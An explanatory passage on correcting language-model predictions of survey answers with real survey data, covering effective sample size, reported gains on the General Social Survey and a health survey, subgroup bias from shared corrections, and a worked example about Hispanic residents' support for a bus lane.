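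The correction works only if the survey and the large file represent the same population, and it can't repair a survey that reached an unrepresentative part of a group or recorded the group's opinions wrongly. It corrects only averages and similar statistics, so it neither helps a user whose assistant guesses wrong nor removes stereotypes from simulated interviews.

The predictions are useful because they reduce the amount of variation that the survey has to measure. If a calibrated predictor explains a share R² of the variation in people's answers, a survey of n people is about as precise as an ordinary survey of

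n / (1 − R²)

people. An R² of 0.10 makes 1,000 interviews worth about 1,111. In Wei and Zhu's tests, the best language models added the equivalent of 2.8 percent more respondents on average for opinions in the General Social Survey and 2.6 percent for answers to a health survey, well short of the gains from conventional predictors trained on earlier surveys. Language models may still be useful for new questions that have no earlier answers to learn from. On self-rated health, GPT-5-mini's predictions were about as closely related to the real answers as those of a conventional method trained on roughly 1,000 people.

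A correction based on the whole sample can make the overall average accurate but the predictions for a small group less accurate. Suppose the predictions are 5 points too high for a group that makes up 90 percent of residents and 15 points too low for the other 10 percent. The overall average is 3 points too high. Subtracting 3 points from every prediction corrects the average, but leaves the small group's figure 18 points too low. Krsteski and colleagues similarly found that a shared correction improved their calorie estimates for men and worsened those for women.

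Each group therefore needs a correction based on its own members' answers, and the margin of error depends on how many of them the survey reached. For an evenly divided question and an R² of 0.10, the margin is about 19 points with 25 respondents and 9 points with 100. Wei and Zhu warn that in very small groups the correction can become unstable and the usual confidence intervals unreliable. They suggest that survey organisations use early interviews to see which estimates are already precise enough, then move effort to the questions and groups that models predict poorly.

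Without any predictions, the council would need to interview about 384 Hispanic residents to measure their support for the bus lane to within 5 points. If predictions helped as much as those of the best language models did on the General Social Survey, it would still need to interview about 374.
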